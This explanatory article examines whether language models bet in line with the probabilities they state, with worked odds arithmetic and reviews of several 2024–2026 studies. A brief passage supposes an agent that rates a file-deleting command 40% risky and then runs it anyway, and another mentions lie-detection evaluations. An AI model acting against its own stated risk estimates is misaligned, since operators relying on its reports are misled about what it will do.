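# Do language models bet in line with the probabilities they state?

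## What it means for a bet to agree with a stated probability

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. A user can ask the model how likely something is, such as a bill passing or a patient having kidney disease, and the number it gives is its stated probability. The user can also offer it a wager on the same question, and its bet choice is whether it accepts or declines, which side it picks, or how much it stakes. If a person has a definite opinion and wants to come out ahead, the probability they state largely determines how they bet. Researchers did not begin to test directly whether this holds for language models until late 2025, and their results partly conflict. Interpreting those results requires knowing which bets fit a given probability, which takes some arithmetic and a little philosophy.

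Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, describe a language model as a function that takes a context, meaning all the text so far, and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The program picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the context and runs again. An answer of "60%" therefore involves two probabilities. One is the 60% stated in the text, which the model produced as a plausible continuation of the question. The other is the probability the model assigned to the text "60%", which could have been 0.9 or 0.3.

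Offering a model a bet starts a new run in a different context. Unless someone pastes the earlier answer into the new prompt, nothing from the run that produced "60%" reaches the run that produces "decline". Experimenters often separate the two on purpose. In *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), the probability question contains the evidence and the event but no actions or payoffs. The experimenters ask it five times per case, in a separate context, and average the answers. Both runs use the same trained network, so one would expect some link between them, but nothing forces the second run to work out 60% again and then apply a rule to it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, conclude from their experiments that a model's answer need not come from such a two-step process, although the more capable models behave much more as if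 it did. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, go further and doubt that a model must have one fixed internal confidence.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a bet wins r units if an event happens and loses 1 unit if it does not. Someone who gives the event probability p expects, on average, to gain

p × r − (1 − p) × 1 = p(r + 1) − 1.

This is positive exactly when p is greater than 1/(r + 1), the break-even probability. A bet that wins 2 for every 1 at risk breaks even at one third. Smolin and Wilder offered their models bets with r equal to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which break even at 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* uses the rule in reverse. It starts from a chosen threshold p* and sets the win at (1 − p*)/p* per unit staked, so a threshold of 20% pairs a stake of 100 with a possible win of 400. This assumes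 a bettor who cares only about the average gain, since one who dislikes risk will want better odds.

In their introduction, Smolin and Wilder raise the case of a model that states a 60% probability for an event and is then offered a bet on it at 2 to 1. The break-even probability is 33.3%, well below the stated 60%. At 60%, the expected gain is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 units for each unit at risk, so by its stated probability the model should accept the bet.

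The counterparty to that bet wins 1 if the event fails to happen and loses 2 if it happens. Here r is one half, so the counterparty needs a probability of failure above 66.7%. The model puts that probability at only 40%, so it should decline this side, which would lose 0.8 units on average. But it should accept a bet against the event that wins 2 if the event fails to happen and loses 1 if it happens. That bet breaks even at a 33.3% chance of failure, and at 40% the expected gain is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 units. A model that states 60% should therefore accept 2 to 1 odds either on or against the event, even though it rates the event as more likely than not.

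Someone who thinks an event will probably happen can still have good reason to bet against it, depending on the price. In a prediction market, traders buy Yes contracts, which pay a dollar if an event happens, and No contracts, which pay a dollar if it doesn't. If Yes costs 75 cents, then No costs 25, ignoring fees, and the market price, which is the probability of Yes that the payouts imply, is 75%. A buyer of Yes risks 75 cents to win 25, so r is one third and the break-even probability is also 75%. A trader who thinks the probability is 60% has good reason to buy No, because it costs 25 cents and, by that estimate, is worth 40 cents on average. The better side of the bet depends on whether the trader's probability is above or below the price, regardless of whether it is above one half.

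A bet counts as a directional match when it is on the side that the stated probability favours at the price offered. As a warm-up, Pal and colleagues gave their models a fair coin and a market that put heads at 25% in one variant and 75% in the other. Because heads has a 50% chance, the better bet is heads when the market puts heads at 25%, and tails when it puts heads at 75%. A reader who doesn't know the prices can therefore learn very little from a tally of how often models "bet against what they believe".

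A single yes-or-no answer also gives less information than it seems to. A model at 60% should accept 2 to 1, but so should a model at 35% or 99%, so an acceptance can agree with the stated probability by luck. A series of offers narrows the range. If a model declines 2 to 1 and accepts 4 to 1, it behaves as if its probability lies between 20% and 33.3%. This inferred value is called the revealed probability, and here it differs from a stated 60% by more than 26 points. Answers can also vary by chance, because programs usually sample tokens at random from the model's distribution, so the same prompt can yield "accept" on one run and "decline" on the next. A single refusal at odds just above the break-even point is therefore weak evidence of disagreement, and repeated refusals at odds far above it are much stronger evidence.

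### Bets as a measure of belief

The philosopher Frank Ramsey explained how to measure beliefs through bets in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently developed a similar view a few years later. On this view, a person's degree of belief in a claim is the rate at which they will bet on it. For example, someone who will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain. This lets an outsider measure belief from people's choices, without having to trust what they report about themselves.

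The main objection is that willingness to bet differs from belief and measures it imperfectly, because it also depends on a person's tastes. Someone who thinks gambling is wrong will refuse every bet on the weather and still have opinions about it. Someone who enjoys gambling, or wants to look bold in front of friends, may stake a dollar at odds that their opinion doesn't support. Ten dollars also may not be worth ten times as much to a person as one dollar. Ramsey knew this and called the betting method sound but inexact. Some later philosophers prefer to treat degree of belief as a basic notion, which bets reflect more or less badly.

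Even a bettor with ordinary preferences may change her degree of belief when someone offers her a bet. Rabinowicz and Eriksson point out in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* that whether she would accept depends on her degree of belief after the offer, not before it. A stranger who offers long odds on a horse, for example, may know something about the horse, so his offer can be evidence about the race. Sometimes betting also affects the outcome, as when a man bets that he will sleep well tonight and then lies awake worrying about the stake. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* therefore separates a person's belief in a claim from her belief that the claim would be true if she bet on it.

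This sort of interference is hard to avoid with a language model, because the offer is part of the context from which the model computes its reply, and the odds are information. A model that stated 60% before seeing a price might reasonably move to 35% on reading that a market has the event at 20%. It should still buy Yes, because 35% is above 20%. Deferring partly to the market can therefore justify a smaller bet, but not a bet on the other side. The objection about tastes is harder to answer. A model has no financial needs and the stakes are only numbers in a prompt, but the word "bet" could still affect its answer.

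### Agreement, calibration and coherence

A model's betting choice agrees with its stated probability if that choice would be right at the odds offered, assuming the probability is correct. Agreement is a relation between two outputs of the same model, so it doesn't depend on whether the event happens. Calibration, by contrast, is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is calibrated, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which they gave a 30% chance of rain. Coherence means that the stated probabilities follow the rules of probability. For example, the probabilities of rain and no rain must add up to 100%.

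A model can have any one of agreement, calibration and coherence without the other two, though people confuse them. Suppose a model states a 30% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, and it rains on thirty of them. The model is calibrated on that question. But it may still decline to pay 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, which breaks agreement, and state an 80% chance that the same day will stay dry, which breaks coherence. A second model, in a town where it rains one day in ten, always states 60% for rain and 55% for dry weather. Each day it buys a rain ticket at 58 cents and a dry ticket at 53. Each purchase agrees with the stated probability, but the probabilities are incoherent and badly calibrated, and the model loses 11 cents a day whatever the weather. A third model in the same town always states 90% for rain and 10% for dry weather, but turns down rain tickets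 at 50 cents. Its probabilities are coherent but badly calibrated, and its refusal to bet disagrees with them.

Real models can also be calibrated without betting in line with their stated probabilities. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence? (2026)* tests models that can either answer a question or abstain, with a penalty for wrong answers, so answering is a bet on being right. If a right answer gained 1 point and a wrong one lost 4, for instance, answering would have a positive expected score only above 80% confidence. The models' verbal confidence was useful or calibrated, but they kept answering when the penalties were high. They scored far worse than a policy that uses the models' own confidence scores afterwards and abstains where those are too low.

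Pal and colleagues likewise treat calibration and consistent action as separate properties, but one of their comparisons mixes different tasks. Verbal confidence and confidence estimated by repeated sampling had nearly the same average calibration error (0.127 and 0.117), while their average consistency with action was 0.361 and 0.614, on a scale from −1 to +1. They measured the consistency of verbal confidence in betting and in the use of a search tool, and that of sampling-based confidence in a task where a user challenges the model's answer. The difference in consistency could come from the tasks as easily as from the way of measuring confidence.

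Asher and Bhar argue that language models are necessarily incoherent. A model spreads a total probability of 1 over all possible strings of text, so the probabilities of "It will rain" and "It will not rain" add up to less than 1 if any other string has a nonzero probability. From this they predict that models will place pathological bets. However, their proof is about the probabilities a model assigns to strings, and a stated probability is itself a string. A program can print 60% for rain and 40% for no rain whatever probabilities it assigned to the two sentences. Finding out whether stated probabilities are coherent therefore requires measuring them.

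### Why agreement matters

A calibrated probability is enough for a user who wants a forecast and will do the betting themselves. Agreement between the model's stated probabilities and its bets starts to matter when the model itself acts. Pal and colleagues consider systems that carry out many steps, call tools and respond to users, and they note that anyone who relies on confidence scores from these systems assumes that the model acts in line with them. Suppose an operator asks such a system how likely a command is to delete the wrong files, and the system states 40% and then runs the command. The 40% may have been an excellent estimate of the danger, but it gave the operator a poor idea of what the system would do.

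Some safety tests also depend on the link between a model's stated beliefs and its behavior. Deception means knowingly misleading someone, so a test for it must establish what the model believes. Smolin and Wilder give the example of MASK, an evaluation of lying that compares a model's statements with beliefs the testers elicit from it. If an elicited belief predicted nothing else the model did, it would be a poor basis for calling a statement a lie.

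*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another (2026)*, by Khurram Yamin and colleagues, tests whether a nearly rational decision maker could hold the stated probabilities as real beliefs and still take the model's actions. The decision maker may have any preferences, so the test doesn't depend on the break-even rule. Instead, it requires that among cases with the same stated probability, the action reveal nothing more about the outcome. Suppose a model states a 30% chance of illness for each patient in a large group and orders a test for only some of them. If those patients turn out to be ill more often than the rest, the model's choices drew on information that the 30% left out, and no set of preferences could explain those choices if 30% were the belief behind them.

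A model could pass that test and still bet badly. For example, a model that accepts a bet only when its stated probability is above 70%, whatever the odds, would refuse a favourable bet at 2 to 1 when its stated probability is 60%. Its stated probability would still perfectly predict its choices. Smolin and Wilder therefore don't take such a refusal as proof that a model has no belief. Its choices may systematically follow an underlying belief, but on a numerical scale that doesn't match the odds in the prompt.

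## How a probability and a bet are obtained from a model

The usual way to get a probability from a model is to ask for it in words. Smolin and Wilder do this in their kidney-disease test, where they give the model a patient's age, blood-pressure history and a few other facts, and ask for the probability that the patient has the disease. The model writes out its reasoning and then a number between 0 and 1, in a fixed format so that a program can find it. Smolin and Wilder also ask for the same judgment on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice among five ranges of probability.

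Numbers obtained this way can be crude. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) asked three models from 2024 (OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, and Mistral Large 2) to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. On 250 logic questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo gave a rating of 100 every time, although they got only 62% and 66% of the questions right. Because these ratings never vary, they can't be correlated with a model's bets.

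Researchers can also measure a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to the answer token, rather than by what it writes about its confidence. If the question is "valid or invalid?" and the model gave the token "valid" a probability of 0.93, they take 93% as its confidence. This requires access to the model's token probabilities, so in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) used only models whose parameters anyone can download. They gave the models a short text about throwing a fair die that stopped just before the result, and read off the probabilities of the numbers that could come next. Models that correctly answered that each face has a one in six chance still assigned far too high a probability to 1. Mondal and colleagues call this distribution a "revealed belief", but it involves no bet and is unrelated to the revealed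 probability inferred from a series of wagers.

Token probabilities tend to be very high. Pawitan and Holmes tested two models on two tasks, and in three of the four combinations the median probability of the answer word was above 0.995, while accuracy ranged from 62% to 70%. They also point out that once a model has written several sentences of reasoning that lead to "yes", a probability near 1 for "yes" may be justified, but that it's unclear how to account for the probabilities of all the earlier words.

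The remaining method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the model answers "yes" in 14 of 20 runs, the share is 70%. This figure depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature 0, Pawitan and Holmes saw about 1% of answers change between runs, and higher temperatures generally produced more changes. The same model can therefore look certain or undecided at different temperatures. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* notes that companies often serve their models at a temperature that users can neither see nor change.

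Of these three measures, only the number given in the reply is a probability the model states. Researchers calculate token probabilities and sample shares from outside, and users don't see them in the reply. These two measures describe how reliably the model produces an answer. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 30% and is asked whether it will rain. The best one-word answer is "no", and a consistent model would give it every time. The token probability of "no" would be close to 1 and all twenty samples would agree, even though the model puts the chance of dry weather at only 70%. Token probabilities and sample shares can be useful signs of confidence, but comparing them with a bet doesn't test whether the model acts on the probability it stated.

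### Why the two questions go into separate conversations

If a model were offered a bet in the same conversation after stating a probability of 60%, it could calculate the right bet from that number. A correct bet would then show that the model can do the arithmetic, but not that its stated probabilities and its betting have a common source.

Asking for a probability can also change what the model does next. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* notes that in experiments with people, a question about beliefs can "contaminate" later actions, and it avoids this with models by using separate context windows. Pawitan and Holmes give an example that concerns changes of mind rather than bets. They asked models to think again about their answers to 187 questions on causation, saying that they always ask for a double-check. Mistral Large 2 changed 71% of its answers, but only 1% when the same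 request came after a question about its confidence. The figures were 50% and 33% for GPT-4 Turbo, and 4% and 2% for GPT-4o.

Payoffs can also change the probability a model states. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* examines six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. Each model first gives a probability without seeing any payoffs. Then, in a new conversation, it sees the same evidence with a set of payoffs and gives both a probability and a decision. The payoffs carry no information about whether the event will happen, so the probability should stay the same. But when the models answered without reasoning, it moved by 16 to 24 percentage points on average, after an allowance for random variation. With reasoning or a worked example in the prompt, the range was 10 to 27 points. Taking probabilities only from the conversations with payoffs would have missed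 this shift.

When a model states its probability and bets in separate conversations, the two can differ for reasons unrelated to betting. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several independent lines of reasoning about the same case, then sampled several probabilities after each one. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. A model may therefore state 60% in one conversation and bet as if it believed 45% in another because it reasoned differently the second time.

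It is possible to estimate how much of a gap chance would produce. Write σ_A for the standard deviation of a single probability answer when the model sees only the evidence, and σ_C for the standard deviation when it also sees payoffs. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* compares one answer given with payoffs to the average of five given without them. If only chance separates the two, the average absolute gap should be about

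√(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5).

The factor √(2/π), roughly 0.8, converts a standard deviation into an average absolute deviation for a bell-shaped distribution. If both standard deviations are 10 percentage points, the formula gives an average gap of 8.7 points from noise alone, so a gap of 9 points between the two kinds of answer would be almost no evidence that payoffs matter. An average gap of 20 points would be much more than expected by chance. Because independent sources of variation add as squares, about √(20² − 8.7²) = 18 points would remain after removing the noise.

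### Accepting or declining at fixed odds

Experimenters who study people's beliefs often pay participants by a formula under which an honest report earns the most on average. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* argues that it's hard to offer a model a credible incentive in a simulation, and hard to justify assuming it has a particular set of preferences. The bets in these studies are therefore hypothetical, and the results depend a good deal on the format.

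The simplest format is an offer that the model can accept or decline. Smolin and Wilder describe bets in which the bettor gains points if the patient has kidney disease, loses points if not, and gets 0 for declining. They then ask whether the model would recommend accepting. This is a request for advice, and a model might advise someone else differently from how it would bet itself. In *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, a bookmaker makes the offer to the model directly, and the prompt specifies that the possible win is net of the stake. Without this detail, a model could miscalculate the probability at which the bet breaks even. A bet that costs 100 and pays back 500 in total has a net win of 400 and breaks even at 20%, but a model that took the 500 as the net win would calculate 16.7%.

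A ladder of offers, in which the stake stays the same and the possible win increases, narrows down the revealed probability. Suppose a model gives these answers to Smolin and Wilder's four bets on one patient:

| Win for each 1 at risk | Break-even probability | Choice | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | Decline | Below 33.3% |
| 4 | 20% | Accept | Above 20% |
| 9 | 10% | Accept | Above 10% |
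| 19 | 5% | Accept | Above 5% |

As in the earlier example, the switch between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 puts the revealed probability between 20% and 33.3%. A belief of 25% would produce these answers, because at 25% the 2 to 1 bet loses an average of 0.25 for each unit at risk and the 4 to 1 bet gains 0.25. The two longest offers don't narrow the range, but they check that the model is consistent. An additional offer at 3 to 1, which breaks even at 25%, could narrow it. Declining that offer would put the revealed probability between 20% and 25%, and accepting it would put it between 25% and 33.3%.

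This ladder is only informative about unlikely events, since a model that accepts all four bets could have any probability above 33.3%. Likelier events need bets in which the model risks more than it can win. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* includes some of these, with a stake of 100 and possible wins of 10, 20, 100, 500 and 1,000. They break even at 90.9%, 83.3%, 50%, 16.7% and 9.1%. A model that assigns an event a 60% probability should accept the three largest wins and decline the two smallest, which puts its revealed probability between 50% and 83.3%. That range is wide enough to fit a stated 80% too.

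Sometimes no single probability is consistent with a model's bets. For example, a model may accept odds of 2 to 1 on an event but decline 4 to 1, even though the second offer pays more if the event happens and loses the same amount if it doesn't. Random sampling can produce this pattern near the break-even point, so it helps to make each offer several times and find the odds at which the model starts to accept more often than not. Putting each offer in its own conversation also helps, because a model that can see its earlier choices can stay consistent with them without using any estimate of the probability.

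Missing answers are a less obvious problem. Smolin and Wilder kept a case only if a program could read all sixteen of the model's answers to it, including the bets. They kept every case for GPT-5.6 Terra, but only 63% of the cases for Llama 3.1 70B in Werewolf, a game where players try to work out who has a hidden role. If Llama's unreadable answers came mostly from harder cases, the remaining cases would make it look more consistent than it is.

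#### Price lists and matched lotteries

Economists often show participants a whole ladder of bets at once, as a price list, and look for the row at which each person switches from declining to accepting. With any such ladder, the switch could reflect either a low probability or a dislike of risk. Someone who believes an event is 40% likely but wants a large margin of safety may also decline 2 to 1 and accept 4 to 1.

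Matched lotteries are designed to measure a person's probability regardless of their attitude to risk. The person chooses between 100 dollars if it rains and 100 dollars if a ball drawn from an urn is red. The share of red balls is known, and the experimenter raises it until the person prefers the urn. If the person switches at 40%, their probability of rain is about 40%. Both options pay either 100 dollars or nothing, so a cautious person and a bold one who think rain is equally likely should switch at the same point.

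*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* uses something close to a price list. In one version of the decision, the model can take a flat fee of 100 or work for a payment it receives only if the event happens. That payment is 110, 120, 200, 600 or 1,100, which gives the same five break-even points as the bets, and the model makes each choice in a separate conversation. In another version, the model can sell an asset for a certain sum now or hold out for a larger, uncertain one. Neither version is a matched lottery, because one option is always certain. A cautious model could therefore take the flat fee of 100 over a possible 600 even if it assigned the event a 25% probability, well above the break-even probability of 16.7%.

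### Choosing a side and a stake against a price

In Pal and colleagues' prediction-market experiment, the model sees a market price and bets for or against the event. The side it picks shows whether its probability is above or below the price. This is no more precise than a single accept-or-decline answer, but if the model has to pick a side, a general reluctance to gamble is less likely to distort the result. Such reluctance can make a model decline offers it should accept, but gives it no particular reason to favor Yes over No.

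A stake looks as if it should add a lot of information. Whether it does depends on what the bettor is trying to achieve. Someone who cares only about the average gain should stake the maximum on any favorable bet, whether the advantage is 1 point or 40, so the size of their stake says almost nothing about their probability. Someone who wants their money to grow as fast as possible over many bets should follow the Kelly criterion, a rule from the theory of gambling. If a contract costs q and pays 1, and the bettor gives it a probability p of paying, the rule is to stake this fraction of their money:

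(p − q) / (1 − q).

The trader from the earlier example buys No at 25 cents and gives it a 40% chance of paying. Her Kelly stake is (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 20% of her money. If she wanted only the highest average gain, she would stake all of it. The same belief at the same price can therefore justify very different stakes, so inferring a probability from a stake requires assuming a rule for how the bettor chooses stakes. Without such a rule, stakes can at most rank a model's beliefs. If a model bets more on one event than on another at the same price, it is probably more confident about the first.

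### Naming fair odds

One can also ask the model to set the odds instead of offering them to it. Pawitan and Holmes asked their three models for fair odds that their answers to the 187 causation questions were correct. In one question, two wires touch a battery and cause a short circuit, and the model has to say whether one of them was the cause. The researchers explained in the prompt that another person could either bet a dollar at the model's odds or force the model to bet a dollar against them.

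The model names the odds and another person chooses which side of the bet to take, as when one child cuts a cake and another chooses a piece. Suppose the model thinks its answer has a 60% chance of being correct. The fair odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 to 1 in favor. If the model says 4 to 1, which implies 80%, the other person can risk 1 dollar to win 4 if the answer is wrong. By the model's own estimate, that person gains 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1 dollar on average. If the model says 1 to 1, the other person bets 1 dollar that the answer is right and gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 dollars on average. The only odds at which neither side gains on average are 1.5 to 1. In theory, a single question gives an exact probability if the model understands it well, while a ladder cannot give an exact probability.

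The models didn't seem to understand the odds well. GPT-4o gave odds of 1 to 1 on 55% of the questions, and on 81% when Pawitan and Holmes used a shorter prompt that just asked for fair odds. Even odds mean that the answer is as likely to be wrong as right, but GPT-4o kept 96% of its answers when asked to reconsider. Pawitan and Holmes suggest that it misunderstood the odds, possibly because they had told the models to be brief. GPT-4 Turbo gave even odds 22% of the time and odds below 1 on all the other questions. Read literally, this means it thought most of its answers were probably wrong, although it had rated its confidence at 95 or more on 78% of them. Mistral Large 2 nearly always gave odds above 1.

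Odds are likely to cause trouble because people quote them in both directions. A bookmaker who offers 4 to 1 on a horse is saying that it will probably lose. Pawitan and Holmes inverted all odds below 1, so that 1 to 4 became 4 to 1. This corrects answers in which a model mixed up the direction, but it also makes answers that really expressed doubt look confident.

Even after this correction, odds were unrelated to confidence ratings in two of the three models. GPT-4 Turbo rated its confidence at 95 or more on 80% of the answers to which it gave odds above 2, and on 68% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. For Mistral Large 2 the figures were 85% and 89%, but this is weak evidence because the model gave odds of 2 or less on only about nine questions. For GPT-4o, whose odds were related to its confidence, they were 87% and 30%. All three models are also two years old, so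 the test is better evidence that this format can go wrong than that current models would fail it.

### Staking freely

In the last format, the model decides how much to risk on its own judgment, with no market price to bet against. However, a number called a "bet" may really be a stated probability. In Prasad and Nguyen (2025), *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ten models debated policy questions in pairs and, after each speech, placed a private "confidence bet" from 0 to 100 on winning. The researchers told the models to think of the bet as a dollar amount, but interpreted it as a probability of winning, so they read the average opening bet of 72.9 as 72.9%. If the bet were an actual stake, there would be no reason to expect it to match the probability. At even odds, a debater with 100 dollars and a 73% chance of winning would stake all 100 dollars to maximize its average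 gain, but only 46 dollars under the Kelly criterion.

These confidence bets are stated probabilities phrased as bets, and they don't always match what the model has just written in its private reasoning. In debates between different models, when the private reasoning contained a numerical estimate, it disagreed with the bet 9.4% of the time. When models debated copies of themselves and could see each other's bets, the two disagreed 20.4% of the time.

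*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, December 2025), a pilot study, used stakes with real consequences inside a game. Six models answered 100 questions in mathematics and logic, such as whether a certain large number is prime. Three other models, Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking, predicted whether each of the six would get each question right. They saw the questions and a short description of each answering model, but not its name. They bet on these predictions, not on their own answers to the questions.

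Each of the three predictors completed three runs in each of two conditions. In the control condition, it only predicted "yes" or "no". In the betting condition, it started with 1,000,000 units of an invented currency, LLMCoin, and staked between 1 and 100,000 on every prediction at even odds. The questions came in four rounds, and after each round the predictor received the results and its new balance. Each run had 600 predictions, for a total of 5,400 per condition.

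Betting raised accuracy only slightly, from 79.1% to 81.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The size of the stakes turned out to be more informative:

| Stake in LLMCoin | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Todasco concludes that stakes provide a useful confidence signal that a plain "yes" or "no" lacks. The order of the four groups supports this, but larger stakes might go with better predictions for other reasons. Each predictor had to spread its balance over 150 bets per round, which allowed an average of about 6,700 coins per bet in the first round. By the fourth round, the average balance had grown to 4.3 million coins, enough for about 29,000 per bet. Accuracy rose from 75% to 87% over the same period as the predictors learned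 from the results. Predictors could therefore bet more in later rounds, when their predictions were also better, which may explain part of the rise from 74% to 89% across the four groups.

It doesn't explain the 99%, which is well above the overall accuracy of any round. But the best of the six answering models got 97% of the questions right, so a predictor could do nearly as well as the largest bets by always betting on that model, without judging how hard any question was.

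Small stakes are even harder to interpret. A bet at even odds that wins 74% of the time gains, on average, almost half a coin for every coin staked, so a predictor with accurate estimates of its chances would usually stake far more than a thousand coins. In the first round of one run, Qwen staked one coin on each of its 150 predictions, which account for about a sixth of the bets in the lowest group. These stakes look more like a strategy of waiting for the first results than 150 separate judgments of low confidence.

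Todasco never asked the predictors for probabilities. The pilot compares stakes with accuracy, so a model could produce the same pattern while stating probabilities unrelated to its stakes.

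## Bets placed against a market price

Pal and colleagues posted one of the earliest direct tests in November 2025 and revised it in early December. They asked seven models how likely certain future events were, then had them bet on those events at a market price. The models often took the side that was worse by their own stated probabilities. Pal and colleagues read this as a gap between what models believe and what they do. The result is hard to dismiss as noise, but the wording of the betting prompt leaves room for other explanations.

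Three of the models are small and have parameters anyone can download (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small), and four are commercial (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Pal and colleagues used 366 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events in politics, science and technology. Each question had at least 100 forecasters and opened after 1 January 2025, the latest date covered by any of the models' training data. One is whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic will have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. Forecasters on Metaculus don't bet money, so the "market price" in this experiment is the crowd's probability, which the prompt turns into payouts.

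The researchers measured each model's confidence in two ways. For the stated probability, the model wrote an analysis ending with a number between 0 and 1, then repeated the number in a second turn so a program could read it. For the token-based measure, the model answered only T or F, and the researchers divided the probability of T by the combined probability of T and F. Neither question mentioned a price. The betting prompt then gave the price, a capital of $100 and a goal to maximize, and asked the model to choose a side and a stake.

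### The best bet at a given price

Let p be the model's probability that the event happens and m the market price of Yes. Yes is the better side when p is above m, and No when p is below m. Each dollar spent on Yes gains p/m − 1 on average, and each dollar spent on No gains (1 − p)/(1 − m) − 1.

Pal and colleagues gave the models one of two goals. Under linear utility, every dollar counts the same, so the best bet is the whole $100 on the favored side, however small the advantage. Under logarithmic utility, the bettor values money by its logarithm, so that halving the capital hurts as much as doubling it helps. If a bettor stakes a fraction f of the capital on Yes, the capital grows by a factor of 1 + f(1 − m)/m if the event happens and shrinks by a factor of 1 − f if it doesn't. The average logarithm is

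p × log(1 + f(1 − m)/m) + (1 − p) × log(1 − f).

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives the best stake on Yes,

f = (p − m)/(1 − m),

which is the Kelly stake. When p is below m, the same calculation for the other side gives a stake of (m − p)/m on No.

The market price of Yes on the revenue question was 0.454. Suppose a model states a probability of 0.60. Under linear utility, it should bet its full $100 on Yes, for an average gain of about $32. Under logarithmic utility, it should bet 0.146/0.546 of its capital on Yes, or about $26.70.

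The researchers placed bets on Yes and No on opposite sides of zero and scored each bet by its distance in dollars from the best one. If the model stakes $20 on No, its bet is $120 from the linear optimum and $46.7 from the logarithmic one. The largest possible distance is $200, which occurs when the model stakes everything on one side but should have staked everything on the other.

Because a model may be bad at choosing stakes, Pal and colleagues also counted directional matches, which ignore the size of the bet. A bet matches if it is on the side that "offers them better odds than their beliefs", so the test compares the model's stated probability with the price. One caption describes models that bet "against the side in which they believe", which could instead refer to the outcome a model considers more likely than not. The warm-up exercise with a fair coin confirms the first reading.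 Pal and colleagues mark every bet on the coin as right or wrong, which a 50% standard could not do because heads and tails are equally likely. A model that states 0.47 for the revenue question should therefore buy Yes at 0.454, even though it gives Yes less than an even chance.

This distinction nearly disappears with the token-based measure, because token probabilities tend to be close to 0 or 1 and so are usually either above both the price and one half or below both. For example, a model that gives an event a 35% chance might put the probability of T at only 0.02. At a price of 0.20, the model's 35% belief is a reason to buy Yes, but the token-based measure counts that bet as inconsistent because 0.02 is below the price. Only the results for stated probabilities avoid this problem.

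### The coin-toss warm-up

Before drawing conclusions from the Metaculus bets, Pal and colleagues checked whether the models could work out the best bet when the probability was obvious. They used the fair coin mentioned earlier, with heads priced at either 0.25 or 0.75. The best bet on the cheaper side is $100 under linear utility and $33.3 under logarithmic utility. GPT-4o and both Gemini models made the best bet every time. For the other four models, the table shows how many dollars each bet was from the best one.

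| Goal and price of heads | GPT-4o mini | Mistral | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 200 |
| Linear, 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| Logarithmic, 0.25 | 8 | 17 | 33 | 24 |
| Logarithmic, 0.75 | 21 | 18 | 33 | 94 |

Six of the seven models always chose the right side. Gemma chose the wrong side in two of its four bets. Its distance of 200 means it put all its money on tails when heads cost 25 cents.

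Llama chose the right side in both logarithmic bets, but its stake was $33 away from the optimum of $33.3, so it staked either next to nothing or about $67. Neither amount helps with the logarithmic goal it was given. At a price of 0.25, a $67 stake on heads triples the capital if it wins and cuts it to a third if it loses. With a fair coin, these outcomes cancel out on a logarithmic scale.

The warm-up rules out the simple explanation that the stronger models can't turn a probability and a price into a bet. But it is an easy version of the task. The probability is 25 points from the price, so a model could be off by 20 points and still pick the right side. The model is also told that the coin is fair, so a price of 0.25 gives it no reason to change its estimate.

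### Results on the forecasting questions

The experiment covered 28 combinations of seven models, two goals and two measures of confidence. The models bet with their measured confidence at most 79% of the time in any combination. Pal and colleagues add that many strong models, such as the GPT series, bet against their measured confidence in a majority of cases. High accuracy or good calibration did not guarantee that a model's bets matched its confidence.

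The models' bets were also far from the best ones. Pal and colleagues compared the models with two imaginary bettors, one who never bets and one who always bets as if the probability were 50%. In the example with a stated probability of 0.60 and a price of 0.454, the best bet under logarithmic utility is $26.7 on Yes. The first bettor is $26.7 away from it, and the second, who would stake $8.4 on Yes, is $18.3 away. Under logarithmic utility, most of the models were on average further from the best bet than both bettors, whichever measure of confidence the researchers used.

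A model can be farther from the best stake than a bettor who never bets, even if it always chooses the right side. If the best stake is $26.7 on Yes, not betting is $26.7 away and a stake of $60 on Yes is $33.3 away. The $60 stake is a real mistake, since a stake that large lowers the average logarithm of the bettor's money, but the model still chose the right side. A model that stakes $6.6 on No is also $33.3 away because it chose the wrong side. The distance doesn't distinguish these two mistakes, so the directional matches are better evidence of whether the stated probability guides the bet.

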